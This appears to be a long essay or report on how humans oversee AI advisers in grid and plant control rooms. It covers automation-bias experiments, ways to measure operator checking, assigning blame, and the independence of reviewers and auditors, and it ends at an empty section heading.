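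A protection relay acts too fast for a person to approve each trip. The decision that belongs to a human is made earlier, when an engineer chooses the current at which the relay should trip and has time to run calculations and ask colleagues. The reviewer should examine that choice and whether the relay operated according to it. If a learned model continually adjusts the setting, the engineer may have decided only the range within which the model can move it.

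The last case is an operator whose override makes things worse. The decision still belongs to her, because she would have little real authority if it lasted only while she was right. But Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce errors as well as remove them. A reviewer should ask separately whether the override was reasonable given what she knew and whether overrides as a group do more good than harm, since one unlucky override is very little evidence on either question.

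An apparent override may be an accident rather than a decision. Amazu and colleagues describe a participant who meant to close a window on the screen but hit the emergency shutdown. Both buttons were blue. In a real plant, the log would have recorded that a named operator with full authority shut down production, and a reviewer would have had to look at the screen design to learn why.

### What experiments have found

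Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). Psychologists began studying both in the 1990s, largely in simulated cockpits.

Researchers measure errors of commission by deliberately giving people wrong advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant. The researchers knew which patients had cancer and set the AI to assess some scans incorrectly. The article presents this as a case of automation bias in medicine.

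It is hard to include enough wrong advice to measure something without teaching people to distrust all of it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave 35 doctors and other senior clinicians 12 short emergency cases each. Three cases came with no AI support, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with a summary and recommendations. Across those six, each clinician received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The study placed the wrong ones on borderline treatments, where a real system might plausibly make a mistake. A training department could copy this design, because an absurd recommendation would test only whether the operator is paying attention.

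*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results from the process-plant simulator experiment with the blue buttons. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. The researchers divided them into four groups with different kinds of support and analysed data from 87 of them.

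The most useful comparison is between two groups of 21. Both had alarms sorted by priority and written procedures on screen. One group also had an AI that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to fix it. In the two simpler faults, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, the AI group reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and performed better overall. Chance alone would produce gaps this large in reaction time or pressure recovery time less than once in 1,000 experiments (p < 0.001 for each).

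The third fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI made little measurable difference here. The group with the AI acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018), but the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.176). Even the difference in acknowledgements may be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly 100 significance tests across all the groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five would look significant even if none of the support had any effect. With only 21 people in each group, the AI could also have helped somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

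These results are good evidence that a correct assistant can help people with straightforward faults. They do not measure automation bias, because measuring it would require the assistant to be wrong. Observations from the sessions are more informative about how people check advice. Many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI, and some used the AI mainly when they realised they had too little time to follow a procedure properly. Using the AI under time pressure is sensible, but it means that people may rely on its advice most when they are least able to check it.

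Some participants tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. Others skipped crucial steps in the AI's instructions and failed to solve the problem. The same tool therefore led some people to rely on it too little and others to rely on it carelessly, a difference that a group average would hide.

The alarm flood also showed that instructions can have little effect under pressure. A supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. A company that responds to automation bias by telling operators to "remain vigilant" should expect a similar result.

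Grid experiments are harder to run with many people because there are few suitable participants. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems if a piece of equipment fails. They ran a pilot with one participant, who solved seven scenarios at three levels of difficulty, each with and without the recommendations, on different days. They measured how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits, and they used heart-rate data and questionnaires to assess workload and trust. The design is thorough and shows how to test operators, but results from one participant can't support a general claim about them.

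### What simulators and students leave out

The volunteers in the chemical-plant experiment were 25 years old on average, and each had an hour of training and an hour of testing. Each fault began 60 seconds after the scenario started. A real operator may receive months of correct advice before the first serious mistake, and boredom and habit are a large part of the worry about automation bias. The experiment probably understates their effects.

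Inexperience may push the results the other way, because a student who doesn't know the plant has less reason to contradict the AI than an operator who has run it for 20 years. Students also have no manager to please and no colleague at the next desk, and their mistakes can't black out a town. It is therefore hard to tell whether student experiments overstate or understate automation bias.

Occupation and training seem to affect automation bias. In a survey experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a sample from the US Military Academy less prone to it than the general public. This gives some hope for operators, who also train to make decisions under pressure, but answering a survey is very different from working a night shift. The study also treats automation bias separately from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Reducing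 one doesn't automatically reduce the other, so training that makes operators more suspicious could replace old errors with new ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried a sensible compromise. Its researchers first ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, who are much easier to recruit than operators. They then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. Research on AI advice could do the same, using students to narrow down the questions and then testing the answers with a smaller number of experienced operators.

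### Losing the skill to refuse

Operators who rarely solve problems by hand can lose their practical alternative to following the AI. Suppose a control room handles 200 overloads a year and its ten operators follow the AI in 98% of them. That leaves four overloads a year to solve by hand, so each operator solves one every two and a half years on average. She may still have the controls and the formal authority to refuse the AI's plan, but she will be less and less sure that she can produce a better one.

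Using an AI can erode the expertise that people need to oversee it, which Gaube and colleagues call a central dilemma. They trace the concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983, and cite recent research on doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The problem may be worse for new operators, who could reach a senior position without having learned to work unaided.

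The chemical-plant results make this more worrying. The AI helped most with the simpler faults, which would otherwise give operators regular practice, and showed little benefit in the alarm flood. A company could end up with operators who have practised less and must still handle the hardest events largely by themselves.

Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, a company could also schedule shifts in which operators work out their own plan before seeing the AI's. These shifts would be slightly less efficient, but a fallback that relies on manual control is a safety system, and a company has no reason to assume it works without testing it.

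### What a reviewer can measure

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to get from a log, followed by response time. If a proper check takes at least 40 seconds and an operator accepts most large cuts within 5 seconds, she is either deciding before the advice appears or not checking. But speed alone isn't a problem. In the chemical-plant experiment, people with AI support were faster and also performed better on the simpler faults.

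A log can also show what the operator looked at before she answered. Amazu and colleagues extracted the number of plant displays that each participant opened, along with the alarms they silenced or acknowledged. For the two groups with on-screen procedures, they could also count how many procedures each person opened. Opening more displays doesn't always mean more scrutiny. The group without prioritised alarms opened more than necessary because its members didn't know which alarm was critical. It is more useful to check whether the operator opened the one or two displays that could have exposed a mistake.

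The most informative measure is whether operators detect deliberately wrong advice. This should be tested in a training simulator, where accepting the advice can't hurt anyone. Licensed nuclear operators have already worked through simulator scenarios in which some indicators showed false values. An AI version would mix wrong recommendations with correct ones, since an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

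*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, uses two measures that suit this purpose. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs was wrong. The other is how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. To calculate them, the trainer needs the answer the operator gave before seeing the advice.

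Suppose an operator disagrees with the AI in 40 training cases. The AI is right in 30 of them, and she switches to its answer in 27 (90%). She is right in the other ten, and she keeps her answer in four (40%). She ends up with 31 correct answers, one more than if she had always followed the AI. A reviewer looking only at her final accuracy of 78% could easily miss how little her checking added.

Small samples make it hard to judge individuals. If an operator catches 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, her score is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If ten similar operators catch 140 of 200 in total, the interval narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. The test is therefore better for judging a control room and its software than for ranking individual operators. Operators also know they are in training, so they will probably catch more than they would on an ordinary shift.

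Questionnaires can also provide evidence about operators' workload and trust in the AI. AI4REALNET, a project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios that covers both, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. High trust is good only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it, so a reviewer should compare the answers with how many mistakes the operators catch.

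### Why a 99% acceptance rate settles very little

Imagine two control rooms that each receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 990.

| | Careful control room | Inattentive control room |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations | 990 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Rejected | 10, all of them wrong | 10 at random: 9 good, 1 wrong |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 99 |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |

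A company might cite the 99% as proof that its AI gives good advice, and a critic might cite it as proof that nobody is paying attention. Neither conclusion follows. The acceptance rate depends on three things:

acceptance rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Here g is the share of advice that is good, a is the chance that an operator accepts good advice, and b is the chance that she accepts wrong advice. The log provides only the left-hand side, and many combinations of g, a and b give 99%.

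Training tests can supply an estimate of b. Suppose operators catch half of the wrong advice, so b is 0.5, and never reject good advice, so a is 1. If they reject 1% of recommendations, those ten in every 1,000 are half of the wrong ones, and the operators accept the other ten. If they catch only one in ten wrong recommendations on a real night shift, the same 99% acceptance rate implies that 100 in every 1,000 are wrong and that they accept 90 of them.

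A reviewer can check the estimate by replaying a random sample of accepted recommendations and judging how many were wrong. She should also read the rejected ones, which are few and quick to check. If most of the rejected advice was good, the operators aren't telling good advice from bad, even if rejecting some of it makes them look independent. If the acceptance rate climbs from 90% to 99% over time while the model stays the same and the grid is no easier to run, the operators' behavior has probably changed.

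### Authority and misplaced blame

A serious argument against naming the operator as the final authority at all is that operators can be blamed for mistakes they had no chance to catch. Suppose a company installs an AI, gives operators 20 seconds to assess its advice and writes in the manual that the operator always decides. The AI makes a mistake that nobody could find in 20 seconds. The log contains the operator's approval, so the company records an operator error and sends her for retraining. The people who chose the AI and the time limit are not held responsible, and the next operator works under the same conditions.

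The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues draw on Elish's work to warn that human overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. This illusion can be more dangerous than admitting that nobody is checking, because it may lead the company to leave out other safeguards.

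Real accidents are rarely as clear as the example. BrainFacts reports that Indonesian authorities blamed a plane crash partly on the pilots and partly on a faulty autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Automation bias had kept the pilots from monitoring the plane themselves. Perhaps they should have noticed the fault, but automation bias is well known, and a designer whose safety case depends on people not having it has also made a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes a related point about armies, where a failure that looks like one person's automation bias may be caused by senior leaders' decisions.

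Somebody has to be able to act quickly. In one exercise that Wenskovitch and colleagues describe, the loss of a single transmission line would drop the voltage in part of the grid to 80% of its normal level. The operator has 15 minutes to remove the danger. She finds no equipment nearby to support the voltage, and the closest generator is off, so she asks for it to start. This isn't enough, so she has to cut off some customers to protect everyone else. If she needed a manager's signature for that, or had to wait for a committee to agree on who was responsible, the 15 minutes could easily run out.

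The reply is convincing about who should act in an emergency, but that person shouldn't necessarily take the blame afterwards. Misplaced blame weakens the authority the reply defends. An operator who has seen a colleague disciplined for a reasonable override will find it safer to accept the AI's advice next time, since she can at least say she followed the system.

A company should therefore give the operator clear authority in advance, and a reviewer should use the four conditions to decide who is responsible for a bad outcome. If the display hid the evidence that the AI was wrong, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or approved the display. If 20 seconds was too short, the person who set the limit has to explain it. If the operator couldn't run the grid by hand because she hadn't practised for three years, her managers should answer for the missing training. But an operator who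 had the authority, the evidence, ten minutes and a workable alternative, and who still approved an obvious mistake without checking it, bears a real share of the responsibility.

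## What makes a reviewer independent, and why it matters

Several people may share the blame when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, and a reviewer who works for one of them has a reason to blame another. A reviewer is independent if the people whose decisions she reviews do not control her pay, her career, the records she sees or the tools she uses to interpret them.

### Pay, career, records and tools

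Who pays a reviewer matters less to her independence than whether someone can cut off her pay after an unwelcome report. A grid company could pay a fixed annual fee into a common fund that hires the reviewer. The company would then bear the cost without being able to use her pay to influence her.

Career influence covers promotion, the next contract and any job the reviewer hopes to get later. An engineer at a public agency who plans to join the grid company next year isn't fully independent of it, even though the company has never paid her.

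A company that controls the records can defeat a review without putting any pressure on the reviewer. In the earlier example, 24 of 1,200 large cuts, overrides and near misses were wrong, and a random sample of 150 gave the reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the company removes 20 of the 24 before handing over the list, her chance falls to about 40%, and she can't tell from the sample that anything is missing.

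A reviewer's tools matter because she rarely reads raw data. Suppose she replays the Northmoor cut in a simulator from the AI's supplier. The AI assumed that 60% of any change at the wind farm flows through Line 7, but the true share was 30%. If the simulator has the same assumption built in, the replay will repeat the mistake. A simulator from another company, checked against the metered flows, would probably expose it.

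### Competence and impartiality

A reviewer needs competence as well as independence. A retired judge would be independent of everyone in the control room but wouldn't know whether the line needed a 200 MW cut. How much competence a reviewer needs depends on the type of review. In *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, Nunns distinguishes an audit, which checks whether people followed procedures, from an assessment, which judges whether the arrangements are adequate for safety. An auditor can confirm that an operator approved every cut, but an assessor has to decide whether 11 seconds was long enough to approve one properly, which requires knowledge of the work.

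Impartiality concerns how a reviewer weighs the evidence, and it doesn't always accompany independence. A shift supervisor may judge a friend's mistake fairly, while a consultant with no ties to the company may have decided years ago that AI has no place on the grid. Since nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, the practical reason to insist on independence, even when the people involved seem honest, is that anyone can verify it by checking contracts, reporting lines and access rights.

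The code of conduct that Nunns recommends for assessors covers all three qualities. It also allows assessors to give advice only if doing so can't compromise their independence. For example, a reviewer who suggests a new alarm threshold may later have to review her own idea.

### Three reviewers who fall short

| Reviewer | Who controls her pay | Who controls her career | Who chooses the records | Whose tools she uses |
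|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier auditing its own product | Supplier | Supplier | Usually the grid or plant company | Supplier's |
| Safety department under the plant manager | Plant manager | Plant manager | Usually the department itself | Often the plant's |
| Outside auditor who sees only records the company picked | Usually the company | Her own firm, which may want repeat business | Company | Usually her own |

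The supplier's audit is useful because it may find faults that nobody else could. It is much weaker evidence on whether the model or the operator was to blame, since the supplier would rather find that the operator misused the product.

A safety department's independence depends on whose decision it is reviewing. It can be fairly tough on a supplier's model. But if the plant manager approved the AI to save money and also sets the safety staff's bonuses, the staff will find it harder to write that she approved it too early. Having the department report to the company's board would remove some of this pressure at little cost, but the staff would still depend on the same employer.

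The outside auditor may be the most misleading of the three, even though she looks like the best, because readers of the report see a respectable firm's name but not the missing entries. This weakness is the easiest to fix. The auditor should check the complete log against the fingerprints stored outside the company and against records such as Northmoor's meter data, then draw her own sample from it.

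### The graded scale in IEC 61508

Engineers already have a rule for matching a reviewer's independence to the stakes. It comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that acts only occasionally may fail no more than about once in every 100 times the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

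The standard requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone independent judges whether a system is safe enough. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the 2010 edition's table of who may do this, which has three steps: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. As engineers usually read the table, a separate person is enough at SIL 1 and only a separate organisation will do at SIL 4. SIL 2 allows a choice between a person and a department, and SIL 3 between a department and an organisation, depending on the circumstances. (A company should confirm this in the current text of the standard before relying on it.)

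*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) draws on the standard in its definitions for mining equipment. An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. Omron, which makes industrial controls, cites a note in the standard under which a company's own staff can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from the main project's. A small company, however, may have to hire an outside firm to find even an independent person.

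Not every functional safety standard uses the scale. Nunns describes IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, as more relaxed because it doesn't tie the assessor's independence to the consequences of failure or the safety integrity level (SIL).

The principle applies well to AI, but the SIL often doesn't, because a system that only advises on cutting wind-farm output usually performs no formal safety function and so has no SIL. A company could instead grade its reviews by the worst plausible consequence. For example, an engineer from another team might review advice to cut 20 MW, while a separate organisation reviews a model that changes protection relay settings. Where two levels of independence are possible, the newness of the technology is a good reason to choose the stricter one.

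The timing of assessments would also have to change. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen describes assessors who spot-check the main documents over a few days and spend another day or two on site. Once a plant is running, they might return every five years. A company that retrains its model three times a year would produce 15 versions between visits, so a significant change to the model should trigger a new assessment.

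The larger gap is that even the top of the scale doesn't specify who chooses and pays the assessor. Intertek (2026) offers companies its services as an independent assessment organisation for SIL 3 and above. Such a firm is separate from the engineers it assesses and may do excellent work, but the client can hire someone else next time.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

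The best evidence on whether a reviewer's independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure emissions. The plant chose and paid the firm. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

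Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the rest for a package of reforms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
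- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors received more money, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

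Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at 75–100% of the limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. They reported 7% of plants over the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms also reported more violations at plants in the reformed group, which no longer chose and paid their auditors. This matters for designing a review because it means the same firms became more truthful under the reforms, and the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

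The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator mostly reserved threats of closure and disconnection for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

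The experiment can't show which of the reforms worked, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately. They also followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat measurements might have begun to collude with the auditors.

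### How far the result carries over to decision logs

A company that chooses and pays its own reviewer should expect some leniency, because the conflict of interest is the same whether an auditor measures smoke or reads a decision log. The degree of leniency is uncertain, since an audit market in which a report could cost less than the measurements it required was probably worse than most, and a large audit firm with a reputation to protect may behave better.

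Re-checks should work at least as well on logs as on emissions, which change from day to day, because a second reviewer can read exactly the entry that the first one read. If a reviewer wrongly passes ten bad decisions and a second reviewer rereads a random 20% of her entries, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Paying for accuracy is harder, because two competent engineers can honestly disagree about whether a cut was necessary, whereas a chimney has a true reading. A bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer might lead the first to guess what the second will think. It would be better to add known mistakes to a copy of the log and pay the reviewer according to how many she finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor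 reports it.

The trial also tested only part of the definition of independence. It changed who paid the auditors and who controlled their future work, but the auditors could always take their own samples. Someone reviewing a decision log depends on records that somebody else produced, so no payment scheme will help her find an entry that the company never made.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of reviewers. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for these plants, but a country with one system operator may have only a handful of people who could review it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it surely does with a power grid. The factories responded because the regulator punished the worst of them, and a grid company has much less reason to fix its display if nobody acts on the review.

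### Do companies leave things out?

The case for outside review rests on three premises: operators and their employers have reasons to under-report problems, insiders share blind spots, and some failures can be seen only by comparing companies. Outside review is expensive, and a general distrust of companies would not be enough to justify it.

Under-reporting is the easiest of these to believe. An operator may not want to record that she nearly missed an overload, and her employer may not want a regulator to read about it. The Gujarat trial shows that private auditors will go along with under-reporting when their income depends on it. It is weaker evidence about operators, whose behaviour it didn't measure.

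The best objection to outside review is that it could make the problem worse. If operators fear that an outside reviewer will use the log to punish them, they will record less. They can settle things by phone, leave the reason for an override blank, or decide that a near miss isn't worth reporting. The software will still record the 11 seconds, but it can't record that the operator had doubts and accepted the advice anyway. The company might then have a more independent reviewer but lose some of its most useful information.

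I think this objection is a good argument against punishing operators, but not against outside review. An operator may fear her own manager more than a stranger, so keeping the log inside the company doesn't guarantee that she will be candid. A reviewer could report on the control room and its software without naming individuals, and the law can protect some kinds of evidence after an accident. The penalties that Gujarat's factories feared fell on companies. Grid regulators could likewise penalise a company for altered or missing records without punishing an operator who recorded her own mistake.

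### Do insiders share blind spots?

People who work together can miss the same problem without hiding anything. The engineers who chose a model probably also chose the cases they tested it on. If none of them thought of switching at Eastgate, it won't be in the tests, on the operator's screen or in the internal review.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight of AI into at least three layers. In the first, people correct individual outputs in real time. In the second, people such as the developers look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. Having several layers helps catch mistakes that are invisible in a single decision, but extra layers help little if everyone in them relies on the same assumptions. For example, a developer who checks for drift using her own accuracy measure will miss whatever that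 measure leaves out.

Nunns reports that safety assessors often find that clients never formally reviewed or approved key documents, sometimes because they didn't understand their own role in the project. Insiders stop noticing gaps like these. But Nunns works for ABB, which sells such assessments, and doesn't give figures for how often assessors find these gaps.

But outsiders have blind spots too. Few people understand both machine learning and grid operation, and most of those who do probably work for the companies or their suppliers. An outside reviewer may spend a week on a strange-looking decision that any operator could explain in a minute. Nunns considers assessors' knowledge and experience the most important influence on how thorough an assessment is, so a poorly qualified outsider could easily do a worse review than a well-qualified insider.

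The shortage is more serious for reviews of large random samples than for reviews of small selected ones. At ten minutes an entry, the sample of 150 selected entries takes 25 hours, while a random sample of 3,000 takes 500. An expert who works 1,600 hours a year could review selected samples from about 60 companies, but random samples from only three. It therefore makes sense to save outsiders for the decisions with the highest stakes. The company's own staff could read most of the random sample, with an outsider choosing the entries and rereading some of them. Insiders can also explain local practice to the outsider, as long as she decides what to ask and writes the conclusions.

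### Do some failures show only across companies?

Suppose two neighbouring grid companies each have an overloaded line. Their AI advisers each recommend a switch that moves 120 MW onto a third company's line, which has a limit of 1,000 MW and is carrying 800 MW. Either switch alone would load that line to 92% of its limit, but together they push it to 104%. Each company's log contains a sensible decision with an accurate forecast, so a reviewer would need both logs to see what went wrong.

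*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the RAND simulations in which a grid performed worse as more operators adopted AI. The players in the model are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers and decide how much demand to take on. The grid's score is the customers' benefit minus the cost of generation, with a large penalty when supply and demand don't match.

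At each step, the program picks one player at random to reconsider its choice. The player chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the action's payoff to that player, the sum covers every action available, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Bad actions are unlikely but never impossible. Players with AI could choose from every possible action, while those without it could choose only actions close to their current one.

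The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind, and also tried giving it to six players of only one kind. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few adopters, the score climbed towards its best level, near zero, and generally stayed there. As the number of adopters rose, more runs fell to a much worse level of around −4.5 million, in units that have no everyday meaning. A player with AI occasionally made a large, bad move, and the next players often couldn't compensate for it. Players without AI made only small mistakes, which helped keep the grid steady.

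The results are suggestive but easy to overstate. The researchers separately tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of picking the best action. None caused the collapse. The collapse did occur in the original model, where every player has the full range of actions and nobody has AI. The danger in the model therefore comes from large unrestricted moves, and AI matters because it might make such moves more common. When the researchers restricted players with AI to small moves, the runs settled at about −970,000, which is worse than the best result but far better than the collapse.

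This supports limits on what an AI may do at least as much as it supports outside review. A company might also find its bad move in its own log, but not the reason the rest of the grid failed to recover. Tapia and colleagues call the work exploratory, and their model can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading blackout. I think the study gives us a reason to look for failures between companies, but very little evidence of how common they are.

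A flaw in a widely used model is a more ordinary case. Suppose 20 companies use the same adviser, which should be wrong in 1% of entries. Each company reads 200 entries and finds three mistakes instead of the expected two. A single company would see three or more about a third of the time by chance, so none of them has much reason to worry. Together they find 60 mistakes instead of the expected 40, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

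Pooling logs is dangerous because they would be extremely useful to an attacker. They show which lines are close to their limits, how long operators take to respond and what sort of reading makes the AI recommend a 200 MW cut. A breach of a shared archive could expose a whole country's weaknesses rather than one company's, and that risk might outweigh the benefit of even a very independent reviewer.

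But the reviewer doesn't always need the logs. The 20 companies could have found the flaw in their shared model by exchanging only the version number, the number of entries read and the number of mistakes. The two clashing switches are harder to find, because annual totals would hide them. To find them, the reviewer would need the times, power flows and model versions from both companies for the same afternoon. She could examine these in a secure room at one of the companies, on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only her conclusions. She should bring her own simulator, because the security rules would otherwise make her depend on the company's tools.

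## Who could carry out routine review

Power companies already answer to several kinds of reviewer, and most of these could learn to read a decision log. They differ in who appoints them, what they see and whether anyone has to act on what they find. The 200 MW cut at Northmoor shows the differences well if it has three faults for a reviewer to find:

- The display hid a better option, the switch at Eastgate.
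- The operator approved the cut after 11 seconds without checking it.
- The AI assumed that 60% of any change at Northmoor flows through Line 7, but the true share was 30%. The line still fell to 93% because the wind happened to drop at other farms, so the forecast looked accurate.

### An in-house team outside operations

A grid company's board could appoint a few engineers who don't report to the head of operations, and pay them from a budget that operations doesn't control. They would have access to the whole log, read part of it every week and report to directors who hold no management job. The team couldn't give orders, but the board could. The team's main advantage is speed, since it can ask an operator about a decision while she still remembers it.

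Nuclear plants already do something similar. According to an executive at the US nuclear industry's own oversight institute, every nuclear utility must run a corrective action programme to analyse abnormal events (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Some of these programmes now use AI to find patterns that people would miss. But they start from abnormal events, so they could miss a case like the Northmoor cut, which looked like a success.

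Self-assessment is a weaker version of the same idea. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* is a standalone questionnaire that helps grid operators decide whether they are ready for a particular use of AI and produces a risk score from 1 to 45. The company answers the questions and exports its own report. This is useful before installation, but it doesn't examine any of the AI's decisions, and no outsider checks the answers.

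Executives might pressure an internal review team, and there is evidence that some have. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a system operator in the central United States, has an internal unit that watches its electricity market for manipulation and badly designed rules. About ten years ago, an audit by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, found "inappropriate" involvement by executives in overseeing the unit, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Calls for Changes to Protect SPP Market Monitoring Unit Independence*. Utility Dive reported that SPP agreed to all of the recommendations and said it had already carried out many of them. At PJM, the largest US grid operator, the head of the internal monitoring unit alleged in 2007 that the company had tried to muzzle the unit (RTO Insider, *Lessons Unlearned*).

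Two cases can't show how common such pressure is. In both, though, the people involved could turn to a federal regulator that took an interest in the unit's independence. A team that reviews AI decisions might have nobody to complain to about such pressure.

At Northmoor, the team would probably find the hidden option, because the log lists it, and would ask about the 11 seconds. It would probably miss the wrong share, because it would replay the decision with the company's own model of the network. If the head of operations wanted to keep the display as it was, the team would need the board's support to change it.

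### Peer evaluation

Nuclear operators in the United States set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) came after Chernobyl and does similar work internationally. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* includes a long chapter on how INPO works. INPO wrote the chapter, so it is better evidence of what INPO's procedures are than of how well they work.

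INPO has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the country. Their dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board. The institute has about 305 permanent staff. It also borrows engineers from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time, and expected about 650 more people to take part in short assignments in 2025.

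Each plant receives a visit about every two years. In a full WANO peer review, some 18 to 25 experts examine everything from maintenance to leadership and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. Midway between full reviews, INPO sends a smaller team, whose size depends on how well the plant has been performing. The team rates the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. Between visits, INPO's staff study performance data from every plant, and each plant's managers receive a summary twice a quarter.

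INPO can't fine anyone. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. The ratings aren't public, but the industry's mutual insurer receives the evaluation reports, and members with bad ratings pay more for insurance.

The plants have improved. INPO reports that the median plant now produces more than 93% of its possible output and that far fewer plants fall into the lower ratings. It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and that regulator's focus on the largest risks.

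INPO's accounts of its own progress don't always match, either. It aims to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030. These events can be precursors of more serious ones. In the chapter, dated January 2025, INPO called this goal challenging. A year later its executive told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both could be true, but outsiders can't check because they can't read the plant reports.

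The two main objections to peer review are secrecy and capture. The chief executives who oversee INPO run the companies it rates. An engineer on loan will return to her own utility, which people from the plant she criticised may soon review. INPO replies that staff speak frankly only if they know their words will stay private. Its members also have a strong reason to be strict with each other, because an accident at one nuclear plant damages the whole industry. Despite the secrecy, if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure that the regulator finds out.

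This defence is weaker for most users of industrial AI, though peer evaluation suits grids much better than factories. A blackout can spread to neighbouring grids, so grid companies have some reason to care about each other's mistakes. They could also build on an existing association, the North American Transmission Forum, which already works with INPO on risks where nuclear plants connect to the grid. But an injury caused by a robot in one car factory does little harm to a rival, and neither company would want the other's engineers on its production line.

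Visiting peers would almost certainly never read the Northmoor entry, and might arrive a year or more after the cut. But a visiting operator whose own software displays switching options would quickly notice that this software doesn't. She might also see people in the simulator accepting advice within seconds. She would be less likely to find the wrong share, and she couldn't compel the company to fix anything. The wind farm's owner would never hear about it.

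### A hired and accredited auditor

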